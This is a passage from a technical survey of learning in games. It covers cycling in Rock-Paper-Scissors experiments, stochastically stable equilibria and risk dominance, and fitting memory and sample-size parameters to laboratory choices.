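| Nash equilibrium, all games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| TASP, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Stable game, gradual adjustment | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Unstable game, gradual adjustment | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant adjustment | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |
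| Unstable game, nine-second rounds, one action each | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 50.7 |

Average play in the unstable games deviated from Nash toward the TASP in all five treatments. Statistical tests rejected Nash in all five and the TASP in two. Payoffs were also higher in the unstable game than in the stable one under every form of adjustment.

With continuous adjustment, the group average circled the equilibrium, about ten times per period in the example plots for gradual adjustment. The direction matched the prediction in every game, including the reversal in the third. The loops were significantly larger in the unstable games than in the stable one, though smaller than the Shapley triangle, as expected if people respond noisily. The stable game also cycled, but its loops usually shrank from one period to the next and then stayed about 0.1 from the equilibrium instead of vanishing.

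Cason and colleagues suggest that large steps kept these cycles going. In their logit model of the stable game with a precision of 0.2, the equilibrium is stable only if the population moves less than about 30 per cent of the way to its new response at each step. With larger steps the cycles persist, though they are smaller than in the unstable game.

Experiments with simultaneous rounds have found weaker evidence of cycles. Cason and colleagues describe one by Moshe Hoffman, Sigrid Suetens, Martin Nowak and Uri Gneezy, with 30 sessions of eight people playing three versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors for 100 rounds. Average play was close to equilibrium in all three. Play was further from equilibrium in the most unstable version, but the researchers reported no cycles.

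### Telling a cycle from equilibrium play

In market experiments by Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman, the overall distribution of prices came close to the mixed equilibrium, but a later analysis of the same data found clear cycles. Benaïm and colleagues developed the TASP partly to explain this combination.

Average play is even less informative if players respond to finite samples. In the unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the rest point for k = 20 is about 28 per cent rock, 33 per cent paper and 39 per cent scissors. This lies between the Nash equilibrium and the TASP, so an average near either could come from players who are not cycling. Distinguishing Nash from the TASP would take at least 600 independent plays just to reduce the standard error for scissors to two percentage points. Plays within a cycle are far from independent, so the number needed would be larger.

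The direction of movement is better evidence of a persistent cycle. Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible mixtures and counted how often the group average crossed it in each direction. Their index is the number of anticlockwise crossings minus the number of clockwise ones, divided by the total. It is near 1 or −1 for a steady cycle and near 0 for random movement. In the stable game with instant adjustment, they counted 24.1 anticlockwise and 5.8 clockwise crossings per period. With simultaneous rounds, the index for the stable game did not differ significantly from 0. A loop that does not surround the equilibrium may never cross the line, so it helps to repeat the count with lines from several centres. Reversing the payoffs, as in their third game, rules out the possibility that subjects simply prefer to click through the options in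 a certain order.

The size of the swings also helps identify a persistent cycle. On the Shapley triangle of the game with losses of 2 or 3, the record's typical distance from the Nash equilibrium is about 0.30. If players drew independently from the equilibrium mixture, the typical distance would be only 0.06 with β = 0.99, but 0.19 with β = 0.9, so the two cases are harder to tell apart when memory is short. The speed of the cycle doesn't help, because the linear theory predicts the same frequency in Cason and colleagues' stable and unstable games, and they found no significant difference between them.

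Finding a cycle does not prove that the equilibrium is unstable. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics* (2019) proves that people who play Rock-Paper-Scissors in separate rounds and best-respond exactly always end up in one of finitely many repeating cycles. Play that is still converging can also look like a cycle for as long as an experiment lasts. The most convincing design therefore compares two games with the same equilibrium, stable in one and unstable in the other, and looks for larger swings in the unstable game that do not die out.

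## Working out which equilibrium lasts longest

A simulation sometimes cannot show what fraction of the time play spends in each equilibrium over the long run, as in the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1. A modeller then has to calculate how hard each equilibrium is to leave.

### Where play gathers when mistakes are rare

Play can stay only in the minimal CURB ("closed under rational behaviour") blocks, which are the smallest sets of actions that contain every best response to beliefs concentrated on them. Players who expect each other to stay inside such a block have no reason to leave.

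A strict equilibrium is a minimal CURB block with one action per player, so the coordination game has two minimal blocks, all A and all B. The full set of actions is also a CURB block, but not a minimal one, and the mixed equilibrium is not in any minimal block. In Matching Pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only CURB block is the full set of actions.

Aurell and Karreskog prove that play concentrates on these blocks as trembles become rare. For any small δ, a record is near a block if the block's actions have a total share of at least 1 − δ for each player. For a fixed β above 1 − 1/max(m₁, m₂), the long-run probability that the record is near some minimal block approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. The proof compares how long play takes to reach a block with how long it stays there.

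Play can reach a block without any trembles. The newest play has weight 1 − β, so both players draw only that play with probability at least (1 − β)²ᵏ, which is 1 in 10,000 when β is 0.9 and k is 2. They then best-respond to it, and if a response is new, the set of recently played actions grows. Within m₁ + m₂ rounds, this set can become a CURB block. The players can then draw only from a minimal block inside it until the weight on all other play falls below δ. This sequence has at least some fixed positive probability from every record, however rare trembles are, so the expected time to reach a block stays bounded.

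Play can leave a block only if a player trembles or draws an older play from outside it. Without trembles, there is a positive chance Q that no player ever draws such a play again. The expected stay in the block is at least about Q/(2eε), where e ≈ 2.718. In the coordination game with k = 2, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, Q is 0.67, so this bound is 123 rounds when ε is 0.001 and 1,230 when ε is 0.0001. As ε shrinks, the expected stay grows without limit, while the expected time spent moving between blocks remains bounded.

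The constants in the proof give bounds that are too loose for practical use. In the same example, the lower bound on the chance of reaching a block within 48 rounds is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Aurell and Karreskog leave open which minimal block gets the most probability, and suggest that methods from older models could answer this.

### Counting mistakes

Two older models, Young's model of conventions (1993) and the model in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), add rare mistakes to a learning process. Both are used to find the stochastically stable equilibria, whose long-run probability does not go to zero as the mistake rate goes to zero.

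In Young's model, players sample without replacement from a window of recent rounds. Suppose the sample size is 20, the window is several times as long, and everyone has been playing B. A player switches to A after drawing at least seven As, because 7/20 is above 1/3. If seven row players choose A by mistake, the next few column players may all draw those seven plays and respond with A. Later row players may then draw the column players' As and also choose A. These later steps depend on which plays are sampled but require no more mistakes, so the probability of moving from B to A is proportional to ε⁷ when ε is small. A player switches from A to B only after drawing at least 14 Bs, so the probability of the reverse move is proportional to ε¹⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 128, and only A is stochastically stable.

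In the model by Mailath and colleagues, a finite population moves towards the more successful action while individuals randomly mutate. In the coordination game, about a third of the population must mutate at once for the population to leave B, and about two thirds for it to leave A.

Both methods favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. In other two-by-two games, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

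In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions under Random Matching*, Ille relates the product of deviation losses to the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of B in their samples at which the row and column players switch from A to B. Leaving A requires mistakes in a fraction min(s₁, s₂) of a sample, and leaving B requires them in a fraction min(1 − s₁, 1 − s₂). Leaving A takes more mistakes if s₁ + s₂ > 1, which is equivalent to A having the larger product of deviation losses.

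The risk-dominant equilibrium need not be the one that pays more. Williams uses the game below, with the action names added here.

| | Safe | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Bold | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

Safe is the best response if the opponent plays it with probability above 0.4, so (Safe, Safe) is risk-dominant, although both players prefer (Bold, Bold).

With three or more equilibria, the cheapest route from one to another may use mistakes that belong to neither. Young gave this example:

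| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 |

Suppose everyone plays 3. Action 2 becomes a best response when mistaken 2s fill 3/5 of a sample, or when mistaken 1s fill 3/8. Fewer 1s are needed because action 3 earns nothing against a 1, while action 2 still earns 5. Moving from 2 to 3 takes mistakes in 2/5 of a sample, and moving from 1 to 2 takes only 1/8.

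For each equilibrium, Young finds the moves that lead to it from all the others with the fewest mistakes, then adds up those mistakes as shares of the sample. The total is 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.5 for equilibrium 2, 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525 for equilibrium 3, and above 1.2 for equilibrium 1. Equilibrium 2 has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable, even though equilibrium 3 has higher payoffs and risk-dominates each of the others in a pairwise comparison.

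### Counting with a discounted record

Counting also works with discounted memory if players respond to the whole record. In the coordination game with β = 0.9, a player whose record contains only B switches to A after the opponent plays A four times in a row, since 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 is above 1/3. A player whose record contains only A switches to B after 11 Bs in a row, since 0.9¹¹ = 0.314 is the first power of 0.9 below 1/3.

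These are not the total numbers of mistakes needed, because both roles have to switch. Suppose the row player trembles to A in rounds 1 to 5 and again in round 7. The column player willingly plays A from round 5, and by round 9 has played it often enough for the row player to do the same. These six trembles are the fewest that work. If both players trembled together for four rounds, the switch would take eight trembles. In the other direction, one role must tremble at least 11 times before the other willingly plays B even once. So as ε shrinks, play stays at A almost all of the time in the long run.

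### When one mistake is enough

The tremble counts change when players draw finite samples from a discounted record. They sample with replacement, so one play can fill the whole sample. With β at 0.9, a single new tremble has weight 0.1 in the record. If everyone has been playing B and one player trembles to A, an opponent with k = 2 draws that A at least once with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and one A is enough to make A the best response. If everyone has been playing A and one player trembles to B, the opponent switches to B only if both draws are that B. This has probability 0.01, but it still takes only one tremble.

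The same holds in every two-player game. If one player trembles to an action in some minimal CURB block, the opponent may by chance draw only that action, and any best response to it also lies in the block. From then on, both players may happen to draw only plays from the block until the next tremble. After the first tremble, each of these events has a positive probability that does not shrink with ε.

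This implies that if ε goes to zero while β and k stay fixed, every minimal CURB block keeps a positive share of long-run play, an inference that Aurell and Karreskog do not draw. The probability of each move between blocks is proportional to ε, not to different powers of it, so the shares depend only on how likely a single tremble is to carry play from one block to another.

With k = 1, this calculation is exact for the coordination game. Players copy the action they draw, so without trembles the expected sum of A's shares in the two records stays constant. If a player mistakenly plays A when both records contain only B, A's share becomes 0.1 in one record and stays 0 in the other. Play must end with both shares at 0 or both at 1, so A takes over with probability 0.1/2 = 0.05. The same is true of a mistaken B when both records contain only A. As ε vanishes, play therefore spends half its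 time in each equilibrium in the long run, although A's payoff is twice as large.

With k = 2, both equilibria are still stochastically stable in the formal sense, but the shares are hopelessly unequal. A stray A takes over about four times in five, but a stray B does so less than once in ten trillion times. (Without further trembles, the exponential of 15.9 times the sum of the two shares of B never rises on average, which limits the probability to e^(−30.2).)

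Larger samples make the first step less likely. With k = 20, an opponent responds to a stray A by playing A about once in 420 rounds when the A is fresh, and responds to a stray B by playing B about once in 4.6 billion rounds.

This analysis applies when trembles are so rare that the record usually contains traces of at most one, which requires ε to be much smaller than 1 − β. In Aurell and Karreskog's Matching Pennies simulation, ε was 0.05 and β was 0.999, so each player trembled about 50 times in every 1,000 rounds. With so many trembles still in memory, one has to treat them as constant noise.

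### Escapes under constant noise

Williams takes this approach, keeping the size of his players' payoff shocks fixed and letting 1 − β go to zero.

The record then usually stays close to one equilibrium. To escape, players must make unlikely choices often enough to push the record against the mean dynamic. Suppose a player chooses an action with probability R each round but happens to choose it a fraction v of the time. Over n rounds, the probability of this is roughly e^(−nI), where

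I = v ln(v/R) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − R)).

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero only if v equals R. If a player chooses an action with probability 0.1 each round, the relative entropy for choosing it half the time is 0.51, so the probability of doing so over 100 rounds is about e^(−51).

For each equilibrium, V is the smallest total relative entropy of both players' choices along any path out of it. The expected wait before play leaves the equilibrium grows like exp(V/(1 − β)), so halving the step size, 1 − β, roughly squares the wait. If there are two equilibria, then as 1 − β goes to zero, play spends almost all of its time in the long run near the one with the larger V. With more than two, Williams adds up the corresponding totals for moves between equilibria, as Young does.

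Williams calculated V for the game with Safe and Bold and normally distributed shocks. The last column gives exp(V/0.1) for leaving Bold, which is the wait at β = 0.9 up to a constant factor.

| Standard deviation of shocks | Cost of leaving Bold | Cost of leaving Safe | Rough wait to leave Bold, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 3.71 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 6.70 | 1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 11.68 | 6 × 10¹³ |

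He also ran 1,000 simulations with the largest shocks, all starting at the unstable rest point between the equilibria. They were almost evenly split after 100 rounds, but nearly all were near Safe after 5,000.

When all past observations get equal weight, the learning steps shrink over time, so escapes from an equilibrium become less and less likely. Williams shows two runs that start from the same point but settle on different equilibria and stay there.

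Williams proves that in every symmetric two-by-two game with two stable equilibria, the risk-dominant one is stochastically stable. His proof mistakenly replaces a power with a product, but the error is simple to repair. In the Safe and Bold game, a player is less likely to choose Bold when Bold has a given share of the record than to choose Safe when Safe has the same share. Each step of an escape from Safe is therefore less likely than the corresponding step of an escape from Bold, and escaping from Safe also takes more steps.

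Both arguments rely on the assumption that the two roles drift together along the most likely path. This is plausible with payoff shocks, because each step by one player reduces what the other would lose by following. With trembles it can be wrong, since six trembles by one player had the same effect as eight split equally between the two.

Williams gets a different answer from Young in Young's three-action game. With logit shocks and λ = 5, the cost of moving from equilibrium 3 to 2 is 5.9, and the cost of moving from 2 to 3 is 2.3. Equilibrium 1 hardly matters, because the cost of leaving it for 2 is only 0.14. Equilibrium 3 is therefore stochastically stable. Young's route from 3 to 2 relies on players choosing action 1, which earns 0 when everyone plays 3. A random tremble is as likely to pick 1 as 2, but a payoff shock would have to make up for a loss of 8 to make a player choose 1,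 compared with a loss of 3 for action 2.

The cost formula depends only on the response function, so it also applies to the recency-weighted sampling process. In the coordination game with k = 20 and ε = 0.05, if both roles drift together, the cost of leaving B is about 0.75 and the cost of leaving A is about 5.1. The wait to leave B is then roughly 2,000 rounds at β = 0.9 and 10³² rounds at β = 0.99. A path on which the roles drift unequally could have a somewhat lower cost, so the true waits may be shorter.

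The result can change entirely depending on whether β approaches 1 or ε approaches zero first. With k = 1 and ε fixed, the mean dynamic of the coordination game has a single rest point, where each record is half A and half B, so the record concentrates there as β approaches 1. With β fixed and ε approaching zero, the record is almost always all A or all B, and spends half the time at each.

### Selection by small samples

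Small samples can select an equilibrium without rare events. If x is the share of A in both records and k is 2, players without trembles choose A with probability 1 − (1 − x)². This exceeds x by x(1 − x), so the mean dynamic raises A's share from any starting point above zero. The share takes 9.2 units of time to rise from 1 to 99 per cent, or 92 rounds at β = 0.9.

Oyama and colleagues prove a general version for a single large population whose members switch actions at random moments. An action is 1/k-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least a fraction 1/k of the population plays it. If everyone samples k others, with k at least 2, such an action takes over from every starting point where someone plays it.

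An action can spread even if only some people draw small samples. For a 1/2-dominant action such as A, it is enough that just over two thirds of people draw two plays, even if the rest see the whole population. For a 1/10-dominant action, it is enough that just over 15 per cent draw ten plays. People who see the whole population slow the spread while the action is rare and speed it up once it is common. These shares ensure that enough people draw small samples to keep the action spreading until then.

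The result also covers some games without a 1/k-dominant action. In Young's three-action game with k = 2, the best responses are always 2 or 3 when at least half of the population plays 2 or 3, so action 1 dies out. Action 3 is the best response to an even split between the other two, so it takes over. Small samples therefore select the same equilibrium as Williams's payoff shocks, while mistake counting selects equilibrium 2.

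This mechanism depends heavily on k. In the coordination game with k = 4, records below the rest point, which is at about 23 per cent A, drift back to B on average, and only an unlikely run of draws or trembles can lead players to adopt A.

### Does the form of the mistakes decide the outcome?

Young assumed that players make mistakes at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, prove that if the mistake rate can instead vary across states, one can choose small rates that bring the process close to any invariant distribution of the process without mistakes.

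In Young's model with samples of 20, suppose people make mistakes at rate ε when the convention is A but at rate ε³ when it is B, so both rates go to zero as ε does. The probability of leaving A is still proportional to ε¹⁴, but the probability of leaving B is now proportional to ε²¹, so B becomes stochastically stable.

In the recency-weighted sampling process, a mistake rate of ε² under B is enough to reverse the result, because one tremble can start a switch in either direction. But with k = 2 and β = 0.9, the reversal would appear only when ε fell below about 10⁻¹³, so A would still dominate at any observable mistake rate. The objection is therefore strong against claims about the limit but sometimes weak against claims about a particular small ε.

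One reply is that mistake rates do not vary arbitrarily. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let players control their mistakes at a cost, so they take more care when a mistake would lose more. In the coordination game, a deviation loses 2 when the opponent plays A and 1 when the opponent plays B, so mistakes are rarer under A, which reinforces the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this to players' attention to payoff losses when they choose mistake rates, and argues that the control costs are not essential.

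This defence is weaker when the two roles have different payoffs. Ille shows that if mistakes or sample sizes depend on losses, the original prediction can fail in asymmetric games. Suppose the row and column players earn 10 and 1 if both play A, 6 and 1.5 if both play B, and nothing if their actions differ. A is risk-dominant, since 10 × 1 exceeds 6 × 1.5. With uniform trembles, leaving A requires mistakes in 40 per cent of a sample and leaving B requires 37.5 per cent, so A is stochastically stable.

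Now suppose the probability of a mistake is ε to the power of the squared loss, roughly the pattern that normally distributed shocks produce. Ille's formula then gives an exponent of 0.625 for leaving A and 0.84 for leaving B, per unit of sample size, so B is now harder to leave. The column player makes the decisive mistakes in both cases and loses more by deviating from B than from A.

Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, asks which choice rules preserve the prediction that everyone playing A is stochastically stable. He builds on a theorem by Marcin Pęski, which shows that the prediction holds if the process is biased towards A. Consider any two situations in which everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second. The process is biased towards A if, as mistakes become rare, a switch to B in the first situation is never more likely than a switch to A in the second.

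Newton proves that if each person's rule has the bias, so does the whole population, whether people revise one at a time or together, and even if each person alternates between rules. For suitable games, rules with the bias include best responses with uniform or payoff-dependent mistakes, some kinds of imitation, and choices that take other people's payoffs into account. Rules with mistake rates such as ε under A and ε³ under B lack the bias. The risk-dominant prediction therefore holds for many plausible rules, though Newton does not show that people follow them.

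Recent work treats the form of the mistakes as a design choice. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players hold a belief about the others, play a smoothed best response to it, and test it against what they observe. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) adds a rule that ties a player's exploration to their payoff. If all players use the same rule and explore less when they earn more, the process selects the approximate equilibrium in which the worst-off player does best. In the game with Safe and Bold, this is Bold, because the worst-off player gets 4 there and 3 under Safe. Risk dominance predicts Safe instead. Giving players different exploration rules can change which division of the payoffs the process favours.

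*Evolving Rules* (2025) studies competing firms that sometimes choose the wrong quantity and, more rarely, the wrong rule for choosing quantities. Because the probabilities of these two mistakes vanish at different rates, one cannot simply add up the mistakes.

Attitudes to risk can change the result too. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) gives agents a risk parameter, written ρ here, that is zero for agents who care only about average payoffs and positive for those who like risk. In games like Safe and Bold, the process selects the equilibrium with the better worst-case payoff when ρ is below a single critical value, and the one that pays both players more when ρ is above it. If agents value a gamble at ln(E[e^(ρ × payoff)])/ρ, where E denotes the average, the critical value for Safe and Bold is about 0.28. At that value,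 agents facing an evenly split population are indifferent between the two actions.

A split can persist if people differ in their attitudes to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) gives conditions under which two groups settle on different actions. In the Safe and Bold game, people with ρ = 0 choose Bold when more than 60 per cent of the population does, and people with ρ = 1 choose it when more than about 29 per cent does. If half the population has ρ = 1, they can all play Bold while everyone else plays Safe, and nobody wants to switch.

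### How long selection takes

A stochastically stable equilibrium may matter little if play takes millions of rounds to reach it. Oyama and colleagues stress that in a large population with rare mistakes, the first equilibrium that play reaches is likely to last a very long time, whether or not it is stochastically stable. Glenn Ellison showed that play can reach the stochastically stable equilibrium quickly when people interact only with their neighbours, because a convention can spread from one small cluster.

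Gabriel Kreindler and H. Peyton Young found in 2013 that selection can also be fast when everyone interacts with everyone. As Oyama and colleagues summarise the result, in certain two-action models where the mean dynamic itself selects an equilibrium, the expected time to reach that equilibrium has an upper limit that does not depend on population size.

In the recency-weighted sampling process, memory length has the role of population size. With k = 2 and ε = 0.001, the average wait for a tremble that moves the coordination game from B to A is about 1,250 rounds at both β = 0.9 and β = 0.999, because a longer memory gives a stray play less weight but keeps it in the record for proportionally longer. At β = 0.999, A then takes about 11,500 rounds (11.5 units of time) to spread from a single play to 99 per cent of the record. With k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the wait instead grows exponentially with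 memory length, so the equilibrium where play starts is a better prediction for any realistic number of rounds than the stochastically stable one.

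## Estimating the parameters from experiments

In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, play took between about a thousand and about 10³² rounds to leave the worse equilibrium, depending on β, k and ε. A modeller can estimate which values describe people by fitting the model to choices from laboratory games.

### From choices to a likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of people's actual choices if those values were correct. The calculation has five steps:

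1. Decide what each player saw, such as one opponent's past actions or everyone's, and pick a starting record.
2. Choose a trial value of β and update each player's record round by round, using the actions that people really took.
3. Choose trial values of k and ε, and use the response function to find the probability of each player's choice in each round.
4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood.
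5. Repeat with other values and keep the ones with the highest sum.

The observed actions determine every record, so the modeller doesn't need to simulate anything. For given β and k, the log-likelihood has only one peak in ε. It can have several peaks in β, so searching a fine grid of β values is safer than climbing from a single starting point.

Suppose that in four rounds of Matching Pennies the column player shows heads, heads, tails, heads, and the row player shows tails, heads, heads, tails. The row player's record starts even, k is 3 and ε is 0.1. The table compares a long memory with a short one.

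| Round | Row plays | Record of column's heads, β = 0.8 | Probability of row's choice | Record of column's heads, β = 0.2 | Probability of row's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Heads | 0.60 | 0.633 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 3 | Heads | 0.68 | 0.733 | 0.98 | 0.949 |
| 4 | Tails | 0.544 | 0.441 | 0.196 | 0.860 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives a likelihood of 0.102 for β = 0.8 and 0.377 for β = 0.2, or log-likelihoods of −2.28 and −0.97. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability would give a log-likelihood of −2.77. The short memory (β = 0.2) fits better mainly because of round 4, when the row player switches after seeing a single tails. If the row player had shown heads then, the long memory (β = 0.8) would have fitted better, with a likelihood of 0.130 against 0.061.

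The search pushes the other parameters to extreme values. At β = 0.2, the log-likelihood rises from −1.17 with k = 1 to −0.85 with k = 21, and approaches −0.69 as ε then falls to zero. The best-fitting player responds to the whole record and never makes a mistake. For that player, every β below 0.618 fits equally well, because the latest tails then outweighs the two earlier heads (β + β² is less than 1).

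A common rule for long data sets is to keep every parameter value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the log-likelihood peaks at −0.85 when β = 0, so even this rough rule does not exclude β = 0.8.

### What identifies each parameter

The timing of switches identifies β. Suppose a player who responds to the whole record has seen only tails, and the opponent then starts showing heads every round. The player switches to heads once βⁿ falls below one half, where n is the number of heads so far. A player who still shows tails after four heads but switches after five has a β between 0.84 and 0.87. Sampling and trembles make the timing noisy, so estimating β in practice requires many switches.

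Choices made when the record is overwhelmingly one-sided identify ε, because a row player whose record contains only heads shows tails only by trembling. Such mistakes are rare, however. With ε = 0.05, a player makes 2.5 mistakes on average in 100 such rounds and has an 8 per cent chance of making none, in which case the estimate of ε would be zero.

The steepness of the response identifies k, because a player with a larger sample reacts more strongly when one action has a small lead in the record. Data from Matching Pennies cannot separate k = 20 from k = 19, however, because their response functions are the same.

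A finite sample is also hard to distinguish from payoff shocks, whose response curve is much the same near an even record. A small tremble makes the two match at an 80 per cent record as well:

| Row player | Shows tails at 60% heads | At 80% heads | At 100% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of 21, ε = 0.022 | 18.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Logit shocks, λ = 3.7 | 18.5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |

At a record of 60 per cent heads, it would take tens of thousands of choices to tell the logit player from the player who samples. Their behaviour differs greatly only at extreme records, which are rare in Matching Pennies when memory is long. Changing the stakes works better, because higher payoffs reduce the mistakes of logit players but not of players who sample.

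One set of choices is not enough to distinguish limited memory from random tastes. Fudenberg and colleagues recently proved that learning with limited memory can reproduce, in the long run, every pattern of choices that random tastes can produce, including the logit response. Some interventions could still distinguish the two. In the memory model, a neutral reminder of past experiences makes people choose a beneficial action more often, and the effect is largest for those who rarely choose it. Random tastes alone give no reason to expect a reminder to change people's choices.

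### Estimates of memory

Cheung and Friedman, in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), fitted a belief-learning model with a memory factor β to individual players across several payoff tables and information conditions. Some players behaved much like fictitious players, with β near 1. Others behaved as if they best-responded only to the last round (β = 0, often called Cournot learning). The rest were in between. A model with one representative player fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

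Belief learning has a rival in reinforcement learning, where players repeat actions that paid well and ignore what the other actions would have earned. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, combined the two. Each action has a score, called its attraction, and players choose by a logit rule on the scores. After each round,

new N = rN + 1

new score = (β × N × old score + w × payoff) / new N.

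The payoff is what the action earned or would have earned against the opponent's actual play. The weight w is 1 for the action the player chose and a number between 0 and 1 for every other action. N measures accumulated experience, and r sets how fast it decays. (Camerer and Ho write φ, δ and ρ for β, the weight on unchosen actions and r.)

If unchosen actions have a weight of 1 and r equals β, the numerator is a discounted sum of payoffs and N is the sum of the discount weights, so each score is the action's expected payoff against the discounted record. This is weighted fictitious play, the belief-learning part of the recency-weighted sampling process. If unchosen actions have a weight of 0 and r is 0, the model becomes reinforcement learning.

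Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three experimental data sets and used them to predict the rest. The weight on unchosen actions was generally about 0.5, meaning that players reacted about half as strongly to what they missed as to what they earned. The sampling process assumes that they react equally to both. β was between 0.8 and 1, and r varied from 0 to β. Camerer and Ho generally rejected both special cases in favour of the combination, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always have the same sum.

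The combined model has been criticised for having many parameters. In response, *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* by Ho, Camerer and Chong fixes some at plausible values and replaces others with functions of the player's experience, leaving only one to estimate. Like Smyrnakis and Leslie's adaptive β, this method is motivated by the idea that the best memory length may change during play.

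### Asking players what they believe

All these estimates assume that beliefs come from the record. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, tested this by asking people what they believed. In their main experiment, 28 New York University undergraduates played this game 60 times against the same opponent:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
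| Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose green with probability 0.4. Before each round, subjects wrote down how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. They earned 10 cents for this forecast, minus 10 cents times the square of the probability they had put on the action that did not occur. Subjects therefore had the highest expected payment when they reported their true beliefs. For example, someone who believes red has a 70 per cent chance expects 7.9 cents from reporting 70 per cent, 7.5 cents from reporting 50 per cent and 7 cents from reporting 100 per cent.

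The stated beliefs swung from round to round, while the equally weighted record soon settled down, and the two typically differed by about 25 percentage points. Subjects' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs about 75 per cent of the time, but to the equally weighted record, or to the opponent's last action, only about 55 per cent of the time. Random choices would have been best responses 50 per cent of the time.

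Nyarko and Schotter then fitted logit choice models to all 1,680 choices, changing only the beliefs. The last column shows the average log-likelihood converted into a typical probability for the subject's actual choice.

| Beliefs | Average log-likelihood per choice | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | −0.6154 | 54.0% |
| Discounted record, fitted β = 0.61 | −0.6831 | 50.5% |
| Equally weighted record, β = 1 | −0.6841 | 50.5% |
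| Last action only, β = 0 | −0.6854 | 50.4% |
| Coin toss | −0.6931 | 50.0% |

The estimate of 0.61 has a standard error of 0.15, but the model fits the choices barely better than a coin toss would. Its log-likelihood over all the choices is less than two points better than that of fictitious play and about four points better than that of Cournot learning. The differences among the models that used the record were not statistically significant.

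The fitted β also depends heavily on what the modeller fits it to. When Nyarko and Schotter looked for the β that brought the discounted record closest to each subject's stated beliefs, the median was about 1.05, and 19 of the 28 values were above 1, which gives older rounds more weight than recent ones. When they estimated β from choices instead, the values centred on 0 and half were negative. With a negative β, an opponent's action two rounds ago counts as evidence against its repetition. The stated beliefs probably do not follow any discounted record. They swing from round to round, and with only β to adjust, the best fit is an almost flat line through their middle, which a β near 1 produces.

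Subjects' forecasts were slightly worse than the equally weighted record they ignored. They earned $4.26 on average from their stated beliefs and would have earned $4.43 by reporting that record. Under a scoring rule without the squares, the stated beliefs would have earned more, but that rule rewards exaggerated forecasts. Nyarko and Schotter suggest that subjects may have followed hunches, hoping to beat a simple average. They also consider that subjects may have chosen an action first and then stated a belief to justify it. If so, stated beliefs would fit choices well without explaining them.

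Asking people about their beliefs could also change how they play. Nyarko and Schotter repeated the experiment with 26 subjects and no belief questions, and concluded that behaviour was much the same. But for the model with a fitted β, their joint test of whether the logit coefficients differed between the two experiments has a p-value of 0.015, which is usually enough to reject equality. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that belief questions altered play in an asymmetric version of Matching Pennies and improved the fit of belief-learning models. The effect appeared only among players in the role with very unequal possible payoffs.

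### Sample size in twelve games

Estimates of k mostly come from average play, not from the order of choices. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, ran twelve two-by-two games with only a mixed equilibrium. The experiment had 864 students at the University of Bonn in 108 separate groups, each with four row players and four column players. They met random partners from their group for 200 rounds and saw the partner's choice and payoff after each one. Selten and Chmura then compared five predictions of average play:

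- Nash equilibrium.
- Quantal response equilibrium, where players make logit choices against each other's actual frequencies.
- Action-sampling equilibrium, the sampling equilibrium of players who do not tremble.
- Payoff-sampling equilibrium, its counterpart for players who sample the payoffs of their own actions.
- Impulse balance equilibrium, where the pull towards each action from missed payoffs is equal and losses count double.

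Their first game shows how the sample size affects the prediction. Up is the row player's best response only if the column player chooses Left more than 10/11 of the time. Left is the column player's best response only if the row player chooses Down more than 10/11 of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player therefore chooses Up 9 per cent of the time and the column player chooses Left 91 per cent of the time. With samples of seven, a player needs seven matching draws out of seven to be persuaded. If u and l are the frequencies of Up and Left, then

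u = l⁷  and  l = (1 − u)⁷,

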